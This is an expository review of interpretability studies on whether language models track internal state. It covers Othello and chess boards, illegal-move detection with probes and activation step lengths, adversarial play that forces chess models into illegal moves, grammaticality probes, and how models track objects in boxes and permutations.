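The share of actual games that contained a violation was higher, at 11.5 percent (115 of 1,000). The two figures differ at least partly because the 7.1 percent is an average over games that were still legal at that point, which leaves out many of the riskiest ones. Spread evenly over 58 moves, 11.5 percent per game is about 0.2 percent per move. That is some twenty times the rate at which the model's top-ranked move is illegal, because random drawing sometimes picks a move to which the model gave very little probability. Some of these violations may therefore come from the random draw rather than from a wrong board or a misapplied rule.

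### Detecting an inserted violation

Cao and colleagues next asked whether an illegal move leaves a trace in the activations. Because natural violations were so rare, they created their own by changing one move in a legal game to an illegal one, then fed the result to the model.

The supervised test used linear probes trained on layer 5 activations, read at the position of the changed move. Each illegal example was paired with a legal one that had the same preceding moves. The probe for legal against illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89 percent on new games. A second probe, which classified moves as legal, R1, R2 or R3, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of this success could come from the location of the move alone. For example, occupied squares cluster around the centre, so a probe that detected only the square and the stage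 of the game would probably beat chance.

R1 was the hardest class for the second probe, and R1 violations are less distinct in layer 5 than the other two kinds. This is surprising, because recognising an R1 violation depends on whether a square is empty, which the model computes accurately and before anything else about the square.

The second method needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next. With *z*ₜ for the layer-5 activations at move *t*, the step length is

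*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖.

Step lengths vary over a game, so the method compares each one with the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same move number in legal games:

*g*ₜ = −(*d*ₜ − μₜ) / σₜ.

The minus sign means that an unusually short step scores high. The final score compares the four values from move *t* onwards with the four before it:

*S*ₜ = √(*m*/2) × [average of *g*ₜ to *g*ₜ₊ₘ₋₁ − average of *g*ₜ₋ₘ to *g*ₜ₋₁], with *m* = 4.

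Suppose the step at move *t* is two standard deviations shorter than usual and the other seven are exactly average. The first average is 2/4 = 0.5, the second is 0, and *S*ₜ is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.618, so the detector would flag this move.

To test the detector, Cao and colleagues replaced one move between moves 10 and 34 with an illegal one and left the rest of the game unchanged. The later moves were made for the original board, so some of them may be illegal too. As a control, they instead substituted a different legal move, which also leaves the later moves mismatched with the board.

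| Method | What it separates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained on labelled moves | Legal and illegal | 0.94 |
| Step length in the residual stream | Legal and illegal | 0.68 |
| Step length in the residual stream | Legal and R2 | 0.76 |
| Step length in the residual stream | Legal and R1 | 0.60 |
| Step length in the best sparse autoencoder | Legal and illegal | 0.75 |

At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 66 percent of the illegal moves but also flagged 37 percent of the legal substitutes. The score of 0.75 is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of eight types of sparse autoencoder, ranked on the same 500 games. Cao and colleagues also tried the size of the activations and the angle between successive steps, but step length did better in eight of the nine spaces they compared.

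An illegal move may produce a short step because it leaves the model with less of the board to update. Every legal move flips at least one disc, whereas an R2 move flips none. A disc placed on an occupied square can still line up with discs to trap, so the model may process it much like a legal move, which would fit the lower score for R1. If this explanation is right, the detector responds to how much of the board changes, which only partly coincides with legality.

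Both methods detect violations but do not forecast them. The probe reads activations at the illegal move, and the step-length score also needs the three moves that follow. The experiment could not test forecasting, because the researchers, not the model, chose the illegal move. The legal and illegal versions of a game are identical up to that move, so the model's activations before it are identical too.

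For the same reason, the results may not carry over to the model's own violations. If the model plays an illegal move because its internal board is wrong, it may also represent that move as legal, and the probe would not detect the violation. If the internal board was right and the model sampled an illegal move by chance, an inserted move is a fair substitute for the model's own. But that kind of violation can be detected more simply, because the model gave the move a probability near zero just before playing it.

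The trace of an illegal move also fades. In another version of the experiment, Othello-GPT continued the game itself after the changed move. Within about eight moves, its activations were no further from those of the original game after an illegal change than after a legal one.

### Boards that no game can reach

Even a perfect detector score may have little to do with how the model chooses its output. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play Tic-Tac-Toe by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The prompt contained the board, so the models did not have to reconstruct it from a list of moves.

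Nagar and Tan then showed the models boards that no legal game can produce. In the model they analysed most closely, probes separated these boards from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer examined, even before the reinforcement learning. The trained models still played ordinary moves into empty squares, as they did on reachable boards.

The perfect score is less impressive because a program that only counted marks would nearly match it. In Tic-Tac-Toe, X has either as many marks as O or one more. Of the 19,683 ways to fill the grid with X, O and blanks, 14,205 are unreachable, and 13,637 of those have an impossible number of marks. Counting alone would therefore identify 96 percent of the unreachable boards and, on a representative sample, reach an AUROC of about 0.98. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that differences in counts explain part of their result.

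The models did nothing wrong by continuing to play, since nobody had trained them to object to an impossible board. Nagar and Tan call the result illustrative rather than evidence about how models encode constraints. Still, it is a clear case of information that is easy to decode but has no visible effect on the output.

A patching experiment on ordinary boards supports the same conclusion. Nagar and Tan took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copy. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing, yet probes on the middle layers could identify whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed with an AUROC of 1.00.

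### The search for a general violation detector

Grammar has many more rules than board games do, so researchers can use it to test whether language models have a general internal signal for rule violations.

Language models' internal states contain some signal of whether a sentence breaks the rules of grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary English sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe also worked on sentences that linguists had written to test specific rules, where it did better than the model's sentence probabilities. It transferred to other languages too. On Swedish sentences, the English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's probabilities.

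Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it to one collection of examples and tested it on 67 sets of sentence pairs, each targeting a particular construction. It beat a control with shuffled labels on 13 percent of the sets in the smallest of their 25 models and on 94 percent in the best. In a further experiment, probes worked at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word before the error. As with the inserted Othello moves, the probe detects a violation that is already in the text.

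A model could use such a signal to make ungrammatical sentences less likely. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features with this role in six models, across 13 types of grammatical rule. They selected the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on their grammatical partners, and set those features to zero. Zeroing a true violation detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical sentences about the same, and have a larger effect on the ungrammatical ones.

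The first condition often held, but the other two usually did not. In GPT-2, for example, removing the features for subject-verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features seemed to affect how probable a sentence was in general. All three conditions held with statistical significance for only one type of rule in one model, GPT-2, and no feature was common to all 13 types.

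This is compatible with the probing results, because a probe can combine weak evidence from thousands of numbers, whereas Hardy and Padó needed a few features that they could remove without disturbing anything else. They suggest that their selection score may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged them into others, or that the signal may be spread over several layers. Wang and colleagues' results partly support the last explanation. Their probes worked best with selected neurons, and about ten were enough for a good score, but probes trained on random subsets also performed well above chance.

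## Whether illegal moves come from a wrong internal board

State edits show that a wrong internal board can cause illegal moves, but not how often it does. To find out what usually causes them, researchers need to collect many illegal moves that a model made without edits and read its internal board at each one.

Well-trained models make few illegal moves in ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity therefore had chess models play against programs that search for positions where the models fail. The programs play only legal moves, so any illegal move comes from the model.

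### Why a high rate of legal moves proves little

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for testing models on whole sequences in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. One of their examples is a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, yet with 1,000 rows its move is legal in more than 99 percent of all states.

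The trouble is that two different states can allow exactly the same next moves. They must differ in some longer continuation, or there would be no reason to call them different states, but that continuation may be many moves long. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare continuations in two ways:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
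- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states. The model should accept some continuations after one history but not after the other, and these should be the right ones.

The distinction and compression tests were applied to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. The model trained on random routes chose a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time, and a linear probe read the correct intersection from its last layer in 99 percent of cases. It scored at least 0.99 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression. In about half of the cases, two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination led to different continuations, so the model's turns depended on something about the route besides the state.

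Some of these differences may be slight, because Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each step a probability above 1 percent. A turn that gets 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other therefore counts as a disagreement. But low scores went with fragile behaviour. Models trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 on compression. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of such a model's turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent of turns, it fell to 6 percent.

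The Othello models of Li and colleagues differed in the same way. The one trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different even when they led to the same board.

### Forcing illegal moves with legal play

Balogh and Jelasity wanted a test without a probability threshold. Let *s* be a legal sequence of moves, *W*(*s*) the set of legal next moves, and *m*(*s*) the move that the model chooses. The model has *soundness* if

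*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal *s* that has a legal next move.

A model is not sound if it replies to even one legal game with an illegal move. Soundness doesn't require the model to be able to produce every legal move. That requirement would be too strict, because earlier theoretical work proved that no learner can in general recover a rule system exactly from examples of legal sequences. But under reasonable assumptions, a learner can in theory learn to produce only legal sequences.

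The researchers trained 24 chess models, all 12-layer transformers, on six collections of games. Three collections contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. They trained four models on each collection. One learned to predict the next move, and another learned to predict the full set of legal moves at each step. The other two each learned one of these tasks and were also trained to make the current board readable by a linear probe.

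The usual measure is the share of a model's moves in unseen games that are legal. This was between 99.75 and 99.98 percent for the models trained on the three largest collections, and about 95 to 97 percent for those trained on 500,000 games.

Each test game began with ten moves from a training game. A program then played White, and the model played Black, always choosing its most probable move. The model failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 games per model against each of five programs, which differ in how they choose among White's legal moves. The results below are for models trained only to predict the next move.

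| How the program chooses White's move | Random-10M, all failures | Random-10M, illegal moves only | Lichess-16M, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97.2% | 44.5% | about 39% |
| Maximises the board probe's error | 54.1% | 13.4% | about 6% |
| Plays the move the model rates least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | about 7% |
| Plays at random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
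| Plays the move the model rates most likely | 17.2% | 6.0% | 28.7% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The Random-10M model makes an illegal move only about once in 700 moves in ordinary games, but the strongest program made it fail in nearly every game. The same pattern appeared when the models sampled from their four most probable tokens, and in another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture.

The first two rows matter most for the hypothesis that models break rules because their internal state is wrong. A program that makes the decoded board as wrong as possible lowered the probe's accuracy well below its level in ordinary games, but it made the Random-10M model fail less often than random play did. If a wrong board were the usual cause of illegal moves, the program should have been very effective at causing them. Balogh and Jelasity take this result as a sign that the decoded board has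 little influence on the move.

The comparison with the strongest program is a little unfair, because that program looks one move ahead for the outcome that counts as success and would do well whatever caused the errors. Random play is a better comparison, but many of the failures in the table are not illegal moves. Against the strongest program, half of the Random-10M games ended with the model wrongly predicting that the game was over. Most failures against random play were neither false endings nor illegal moves, and were probably outputs that don't form a move at all, such as "e8q".

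Counting only illegal moves gives a different result. In all eight models trained on 2 million or 10 million random games, the program that attacks the probe produced between 1.3 and 2.5 times as many illegal moves as random play. So badly decoded boards and illegal moves tend to occur together, but this doesn't show that the first cause the second. The program that plays the least likely move doesn't use the probe, yet it produced even more illegal moves in all eight models. Both programs lead the game into unfamiliar positions, which could make the board harder to decode and legal moves harder to find.

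The high Lichess figure in the last row comes mostly from false endings, which account for 21.2 of its 28.7 percentage points. Illegal moves account for only 3.0. About 70 percent of the human games in that collection stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigned, and the model may simply have learned to stop early too.

### Would the move be legal on the decoded board?

A more direct test is to check each illegal move against the decoded board. Suppose Black has a rook on a8 and a pawn on a7, and the model plays the rook to a5, which is illegal because the pawn is in the way. If the decoded board has a7 empty, the move would be legal on that board, and the error looks like a state failure. If the decoded board has the pawn on a7, the move is illegal there too, and a wrong board does not explain it.

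In games against the program that maximises the probe's error, Balogh and Jelasity computed the share of illegal moves that would be legal on the decoded board.

| Training games | Next move | All legal moves | Next move, plus board | All legal moves, plus board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 38.6% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 30.5% | 51.4% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| 2 million random | 27.9% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 25.9% |
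| 10 million random | 14.4% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 18.1% | 12.4% | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 19.3% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

(The paper's running text describes the ratio the other way round, as the share of moves that are also illegal on the decoded board. The caption gives the definition used here, and only that definition fits the authors' conclusion.)

In every model trained on one of the three largest collections, more than 80 percent of illegal moves broke the rules even on the board that the probe read from the model's activations. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that good models make illegal moves because their internal board is wrong.

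For the models trained on 500,000 games, the share is between 26 and 58 percent. State errors may therefore explain more of the violations in poorly trained models, or the probes may be less accurate for those models. In the model trained on 500,000 random games to predict the next move, the probe was right on 84 percent of squares, which leaves about ten wrong squares per board. With that many errors, an illegal move could easily look legal by accident.

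The models trained jointly with a probe help separate these explanations. With the same 500,000 random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy to 98.3 percent, or about one wrong square per board. But the share of illegal moves that would be legal on the decoded board fell only from 38.6 to 36.5 percent, so bad decoding in ordinary positions is probably not the whole reason the share is high.

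Multiplying these shares by the rate of illegal moves shows roughly what more training improves. After training on 500,000 random games, the next-move model made an illegal move in 70 percent of its games against this program. About 27 percent of the games ended in a move that was legal on the decoded board, and 43 percent in one that was not. With 10 million training games, the figures were about 2 and 11 percent. Illegal moves that fit a wrong board became about fourteen times rarer, and the others only about four times. The models seem to have learned to track the pieces faster than they learned to follow every rule about moving them.

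This calculation assumes that the shares cover only illegal moves, not false endings, as the caption implies. If the total included false endings, the decoded board could allow up to 49 percent of the actual illegal moves in the smaller model and 58 percent in the larger one. The trend would then disappear for these two models but remain for the ones trained jointly with a probe.

The kinds of illegal move give some independent evidence. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures into seven types and consider only two clear signs of a wrong board: moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. Two other types were always among the most common. In one, the model picks a piece that cannot move, for example because it is blocked or can't stop a check. The other includes jumping over pieces, illegal castling and moving the king next to the opposing king. The strongest program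 caused errors in applying the movement rules more often than the others did.

Such errors can still come from a wrong internal board. A model whose internal board omits or misplaces a distant bishop may move its king into check. Models trained on random games did worst on king moves, whose legality depends on pieces all over the board, so a single wrong square anywhere could lead to an illegal move.

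### Training on the board, strange openings and long games

If a poor internal board were the main obstacle, training a model to represent the board better should reduce its illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity found almost no such effect. On 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy on squares from 95.5 to practically 100 percent. The rate of legal moves in ordinary games stayed at about 99.9 percent, and the strongest program's success rate went from 97.2 to 97.6 percent. On the Lichess games, that program's success rate fell slightly, from about 39 to about 35 percent.

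Toshniwal and colleagues found that access to the board state during training helps when the dataset is small. Balogh and Jelasity saw no such benefit from a joint probe, even with 500,000 games. But the methods are not equivalent. For some models, Toshniwal and colleagues put piece labels in the move list, where the models could use them directly to predict moves. Training with a joint probe only encourages the board to be readable at the last layer, so the model can store a copy there that plays no part in choosing moves.

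Joint training therefore shows that these models do not fail because the board is hard to read at the last layer. Training on the full set of legal moves addresses the rules more directly, and it made models harder to defeat. On 10 million random games, it extended the average game against the program that attacks the probe from 44 to 113 moves. These models still often failed eventually, because many broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in the training data.

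Balogh and Jelasity infer from this breakdown that the models don't use an abstract board independent of game length, but the breakdown doesn't establish this. Their GPT-2-style models learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained. Using these untrained vectors could disturb the internal board, the calculation of legal moves, or both. Some of the LLaMA models, which encode sequence position differently, could still make legal moves after move 150.

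Unfamiliar openings also made the models fail more often. The strongest program's success rate rose from about 39 to 67 percent when the Lichess model started from 20 random moves instead of 10 familiar ones, then to 79 percent after 40 random moves and 86 percent after 60. Against random play, the failure rate rose from 11 to 50 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on sensible games tends to return to familiar positions, which hides gaps in what it has learned about the rules. Some of the increase may have come from starting later in the game, with fewer moves left before the length limit.

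A model may fail in an unusual position because its internal board is wrong or because it lacks a rule of thumb for that arrangement of pieces. Chawla and colleagues' Othello probes lost much of their accuracy on unusual sequences, so a wrong internal board is a real possibility.

### How edits can succeed when the last layer has no influence

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models, which seems to contradict Karvonen's successful edits. Both studies used the same collection of Lichess games, so the training data are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

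The layer probably does. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, while the successful edits changed the middle ones. Karvonen's appendix reports what happens when an edit deletes a piece at just one layer of the eight-layer model:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
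| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

Without any edit the figure is 41.0 percent, so an edit at the last layer has almost no effect. An edit at the fifth layer works nearly as well as one spread over several layers. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same decline in Othello, and their analysis of attention suggests that it happens because the model has largely finished building its internal board by layers 7 and 8. In layer 4 of their eight-layer model, nearly all of the attention heads (a layer's separate attention units) tracked either the player's own moves or the opponent's, compared with only about a quarter in layers 7 and 8.

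The model's structure is another reason to expect a board at the last layer to explain little. The model scores each possible token with a weighted sum of that layer's values. Whether a piece can move depends on combinations of squares, such as a rook with at least one open line, and a weighted sum cannot express such combinations in general. The model therefore has to compute legality before the last layer.

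*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) draws a related distinction between reading a state and controlling it. One layer can be enough to read a state, but a model may build and use that state over several layers, so controlling it may require edits at more than one of them. A null result at the last layer therefore doesn't rule out strong effects at earlier layers.

The last layer may not hold the part of the board that matters. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how models generalise to new tasks that depend on the board. It found that the models often treated two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. They recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, rather than the whole position. For such a model, some errors in a full-board probe are harmless, and a program that maximises those errors may be targeting details the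 model never needed.

Balogh and Jelasity also use gradients to argue for independence. For the activations at the last layer, they computed the direction in which a small change would most increase the probe's error and the direction in which it would most increase the error in predicting the next move. The average cosine distance between the two directions (one minus the cosine of the angle) was between 0.966 and 1.000, so they were almost at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity read this as evidence that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the activations.

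But almost any two directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. For random directions in *d* dimensions, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The models have 768 dimensions, so

1/√768 ≈ 0.036.

The measured average cosines range from 0 to 0.034, no larger than the typical cosine for a single random pair. But random pairs averaged over 10,000 games would have a cosine much closer to zero than 0.034, so the highest values may reflect a slight connection between the two tasks.

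The gradients would probably look like this even in a model that relied on the board completely. When such a model mispredicts a move in a human game, it is usually because the player chose a different legal move. The correction then concerns the player's preferences, while the correction to the probe concerns the squares it misread, so there is no reason for the two to point the same way.

The selection of games could bias the share in either direction. The program searched for positions where the decoded board was wrong, which should have made it easier to find illegal moves that a wrong board explains. This makes it more striking that the share stayed below 20 percent in the well-trained models. But the program may have found positions where the probe misread the board that the model used. An illegal move could then fit the model's own wrong board without fitting the decoded one. These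 results therefore don't establish the share in ordinary games. The share also differs from the attributable share, which depends on how often the model breaks the rules when its board is right.

The findings that hold up support a narrower claim than that the board has no causal role. The models are not sound, which can be shown without a probe. When a well-trained model makes an illegal move under adversarial attack, its last layer usually encodes a board on which the move is illegal. So the model has not simply lost the information it would need to reject the move, which is hard to reconcile with a version of the hypothesis in which the state is missing or garbled throughout the network.

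Illegal moves could still come from a wrong internal board. The middle layers may have held a wrong board while the model was choosing its move, and later layers may then have corrected it. A model trained jointly with a probe could also carry two boards, an accurate one for the probe and a less accurate one for choosing moves. Researchers could test this by correcting any errors in the middle-layer board when the model makes an illegal move, and checking whether the move becomes legal.

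### A correct state read from the wrong place

The chess results do not explain how a model can have the right information and still give the wrong output. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (Ootani, 2026) studies a case small enough to check completely. Its world contains two objects, one on the left and one on the right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, so there are 256 possible states. The models have 6,000 to 10,000 parameters and answer questions such as "shape of left".

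The models learned to answer three of the four questions, but their training never included the fourth, "shape of right". When Ootani asked it, they did no better than chance (25 percent). In two versions, the model received the state as a list of separate properties instead of a text description. A linear probe could read the correct shape from these models' final-token activations about 95 percent of the time, yet they answered correctly only 18 and 22 percent of the time. When the two objects had different shapes, they gave the left object's shape 71 and 87 percent of the time.

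Ootani tested which object the answer depended on by changing one shape in the input and keeping everything else the same. Changing the shape on the right, which should have determined the answer, had almost no effect. When the shape on the left changed, the answer matched the new shape in 71 percent of cases for one version and 86 percent for the other. On the familiar question "shape of left", the same models' answers followed the left object every time. When the models answered wrongly, they had the correct state but used the wrong part of it, which is an application failure.

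The high probe score is less surprising than it looks, because these models add the encoded state to every token. The probe may largely be reading the input as it passes through. Nor did the models have to track anything, since they received the finished state rather than a series of moves. The training also gave them little reason to learn a general rule, as they could memorise the answers to the three questions they saw. (The paper's second version withdraws two claims from the first, about shared parameters and a brief early success on the unseen question, but neither affects this result.)

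The models that received the two objects as a text description also answered at chance, but in their case a probe at the end of the question, where the model had to respond, could identify the correct shape only 28 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The description determined the answer exactly, yet almost none of that information was readable at that point.

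## What general language models keep track of

In chess and Othello, every prediction depends on the current board, so training on moves rewards a model for representing it. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires tracking state this closely. For example, a story may never mention an apple again after someone puts it in a box. A general language model might therefore keep no up-to-date state at all, in which case there would be no state to decay over a long task.

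### Early evidence from beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a state in BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the models on two kinds of story. One describes several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other is a text adventure in which a player opens containers and picks things up. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the words for a beaker or an object to predict which statements about it were true after the last step.

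For T5, the probe got every fact right for 75.5 percent of beakers and 96.9 percent of objects in the adventure. The best simple guesses, such as assuming nothing had changed, were right for about 63 and 82 percent. The probe recovered the complete state, with every fact right, in only 14 percent of the beaker stories and 54 percent of the adventures.

Li, Nye and Andreas then edited the state representation. They ran each model on two texts with the same opening description, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the first text's activations, they replaced the ones for the second beaker's description with the corresponding activations from the second text. The result should encode two empty beakers, a situation that neither text describes. After the edit, 75 percent of T5's next instructions were consistent with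 both beakers being empty, compared with 38 and 29 percent for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 58 percent, compared with 20 and 16.

So the generated text depends on the decoded state. But BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations for a beaker's opening description can already reflect a later instruction. Most current language models process text only from left to right. Their activations for the opening description stay the same whatever follows, so an updated state would have to appear at later words. Li, Nye and Andreas also left open whether errors in the generated text come from errors in the state.

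### Seven boxes and one question

Tang and colleagues studied left-to-right models with the box task. Each prompt describes the objects in seven boxes, then up to twelve changes, and ends with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box. In their example, a peach starts in Box 1 and an apple in Box 0. A watch goes into Box 1, a jar leaves Box 2, and the apple moves to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple.

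The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the". The first set predicted which box each object was in, whichever box the question concerned. The second predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. Both sets should succeed if the model updates a complete inventory as it reads, but only the second should succeed if the model collects facts only about the queried box.

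In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 accuracy at all layers (chance is about 0.12). The probes for the queried box reached about 0.9. Both accuracies count only objects that the text mentions. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations contained some information about the whole story, but that information was not organised by box.

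The low score is close to what a model without an inventory should produce. Suppose the activations encode the queried box perfectly and contain nothing about the other six. A location probe would then be right for the one-seventh of objects in the queried box and would have to guess among six boxes for the rest:

1/7 + 6/7 × 1/6 = 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

The high score should be compared with the score of a probe that always answers "not in the box," rather than with a coin toss. Such a probe would be right about 86 percent of the time, because roughly six out of seven mentioned objects are outside the queried box. The results for objects inside the box are more informative. The probes found 63 percent of these objects, and 57 percent of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. The probes can therefore read the contents of the queried box, but far from perfectly.

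A model could instead spread its inventory over the text, encoding what each box now holds in its activations at the words of that box's instructions. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the box number in each instruction. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29 percent of the objects in the box, and 13 percent of their positive answers were right. In Llama, the figures were 51 and 15 percent. The probes read only the last layer, so they could have missed an inventory in the middle layers, where edits to models' internal representations of chess and Othello boards work best.

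After reading the question, the models seem to gather all the relevant facts in parallel rather than work through the changes in order. If they worked in order, earlier layers should encode what the box held before the last change, and later layers its final contents. But probe accuracy for the earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers, even though this test used only prompts that the models had answered correctly.

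A model that does the task well may not work the same way. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama listed the contents completely and correctly for only 2 to 29 percent of non-empty boxes, depending on how many changes affected the box. Llama's accuracy on boxes affected by one change rose from 29 to 91 percent when the prompt included two worked examples, but the probes used prompts without them. Both models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

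### How the model finds an object

To find out how the models retrieve an object, Tang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with those from another prompt and measured the effect on the answer. In CodeLlama, about 110 heads do most of the work. For the peach in Box 1, the steps are:

1. In early layers, at the "1" in the sentence that places the peach in Box 1, heads attend to the sentence and record the peach's position in the order of objects.
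2. In middle layers, at the "1" in the question, heads attend to the earlier "1" and copy the recorded position.
3. At the final "the", other middle-layer heads attend to the "1" in the question and copy the position from there.
4. In later layers, heads at the final "the" attend to the object at that position and make its name more likely as the next word.

The second and third steps pass on an object's position, not its name. The researchers showed this with two prompts with the same structure but different objects in a different order. In the original prompt, the first two objects were an apple in Box 1 and a piece of jade in Box 2, and the question was about Box 1. In the other prompt, the answer was the second object. When they copied the middle-layer activations at the final "the" from the other prompt into the original, the model named the jade, the second object in the original prompt.

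CodeLlama processes objects that arrive later, such as the watch, in the same steps. Different heads handle the first two steps, but the position information passes through almost the same directions in the activations. When a box had original contents and received one addition, though, the model listed everything correctly only 19 percent of the time. It usually named either the original contents or the addition, but not both.

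### Removal as a tag on the object

Removing an object is harder to represent, because the sentence that placed it in the box is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that the models mark the object as removed, using what the paper calls a "remove tag", and then rank its name lower among the possible answers.

The tag should apply to a pair, such as the jar and Box 2. Probes could read whether each pair existed or had been removed, both at the word "jar" and at the number "2" in the removal instruction. To find out which the model used, the researchers erased the probe's directions from the activations at one word at a time. Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again, while erasing it at "2" had no effect. So the model uses a tag on the object that doesn't depend on the box, and the object becomes a less likely answer for every box.

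In the original test, this shortcut never caused an error. Each object appeared in only one box, so an object removed from its box was gone from the whole story. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where the shortcut should fail, and wrote 300 prompts for each:

- **Wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the instruction removes it from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- **Two of a kind.** Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
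- **Return.** The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

They then tried to repair the errors by cancelling the tag at the object's name in the removal instruction.

| Situation | Model | Object wrongly left out | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| Wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
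| Two of a kind | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| Return | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
| Return | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

The repair would therefore reduce CodeLlama's error rate from 84 to about 29 percent in the first situation and from 56 to about 15 percent in the second. These are best cases because they use whichever single layer worked best. The repair helps much less when the peach returns, probably because the model must also determine which instruction came last. Llama's 50 percent in that situation is based on only a few errors.

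The "wrong box" errors have another possible explanation. A person told to remove the hat from Box 0 might assume the speaker had confused the boxes and so take the hat out of Box 3. This explanation is less plausible for the two pills, where errors were still common.

In all three situations, the prompt contains everything the model needs, but the model assembles the wrong contents for the queried box. These are state failures, although the model hasn't lost information over time. They don't explain the ordinary errors. When CodeLlama answered a normal removal question wrongly, it had suppressed the removed object about as strongly as when it answered correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that something other than a faulty tag probably causes those errors.

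### Small models that do compute the state

Transformers can learn to combine a long series of changes when the task requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order.

Many of the models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. If *a*ₜ is the rearrangement at step *t*, then after layer *l* the activations at that step encode the combined effect of the last 2ˡ rearrangements:

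*a*ₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁ *a*ₜ.

The first layer covers two steps, the second covers four and the third covers eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 steps, since 2⁷ is 128. Results from probes and activation patching both matched this pattern. The share of steps at which a probe could read the correct order grew roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers depended less and less on the early part of the sequence.

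Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders. They then found the exact order by a similar process of combination. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that updated the order one step at a time, so even here the model recomputes the state from the list of changes.

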